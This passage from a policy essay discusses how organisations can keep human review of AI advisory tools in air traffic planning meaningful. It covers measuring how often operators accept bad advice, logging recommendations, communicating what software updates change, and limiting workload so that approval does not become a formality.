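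To use the formula, the organisation has to know how often the advice is good. Experienced staff can assess a sample of it afterwards, without seeing what the operator decided. A random sample is inefficient because it contains few errors. If 5% of the advice is bad, 200 cases contain about ten errors, and if operators accepted five of those, the true share of bad advice they accept could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. If all 200 cases come from storms, about 80 contain errors, and if operators accepted 40 of those, the range narrows to between 39% and 61%.

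A useful log records the recommendation, the data and software version behind it, what the screen showed, whether the operator accepted, changed or rejected it or let it expire, and a short reason for that outcome. In a chain like SMART's, where specialists in Washington can discard a recommendation before local managers see it, the log should start in Washington. A record kept only at the local facility will omit the poor recommendations the specialists discarded and make the tool look better than it is.

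The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for this purpose. An airport that uses a certain runway configuration twice a year would have one example or none in its log.

### Announcing what an update changes

An experiment by Bansal and colleagues showed that operators who have learned an adviser's weak spots can do worse after an update that improves its average accuracy. Before installing a new version, the organisation can run it on last month's cases and compare its recommendations with the old ones. Suppose they differ in 50 cases out of 1,000, and reviewers judge the new advice better in 35 and worse in 15. Staff need to hear about both groups so they know where they can stop overriding the adviser and where they should start.

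A release note that reports "improved accuracy" gives planners neither. It would be better to show them a few of the cases side by side, explain what the cases have in common, and let planners practise on them. This takes time, which is a reason to install fewer, larger updates. TenneT made a similar choice with its list of grid plans.

SMART also revises its recommendations during the day as conditions change. A manager who sees a new route should be able to tell whether it results from a change in the weather or a software update. Otherwise, managers may mistake the effect of an update for a response to the weather and not report it.

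### When review becomes a formality

Critics of human oversight argue that these measures will fail on a busy shift. They say a person with too many recommendations and too little time will approve them all, so the organisation will have someone to blame but no real safeguard. There is evidence for this. The controllers in Westin's study accepted more advisories in heavy traffic than in light traffic, although all of that advice was workable. The FAA is thousands of certified controllers short, and many work compulsory overtime, so staff at its local facilities may have little attention to spare.

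Incentives can have the same effect as workload. If a manager has to justify every rejection to headquarters but can accept with one click, accepting is the easier choice even on a quiet day. A target for the acceptance rate would make this worse.

An organisation can control much of the workload. SMART plans hours or days ahead, so its users have more time than a controller handling flight A. A manager who can spare ten minutes an hour and needs two minutes per review can check five recommendations an hour. If twelve arrive, the software can show the five that matter most and let the rest expire without taking effect. Leaving advice unused causes some delay and uses extra fuel, but managers read every plan they approve.

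This reply works for planning tools but is much weaker for advisories that arrive minutes before a conflict, because a controller can't delay the conflict to get more time to think. If tests show that people can't catch bad advice at the pace of the job, the organisation should stop counting their approval as protection. It should then either approve the adviser to the standard it would need if it acted alone or restrict what it may recommend.

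The organisation can use the planted errors to set a limit on recommendations per hour. If managers in the simulator catch nine in ten errors at five recommendations an hour but only half at twelve, the organisation has a reason to set the limit at five and staff the room accordingly.
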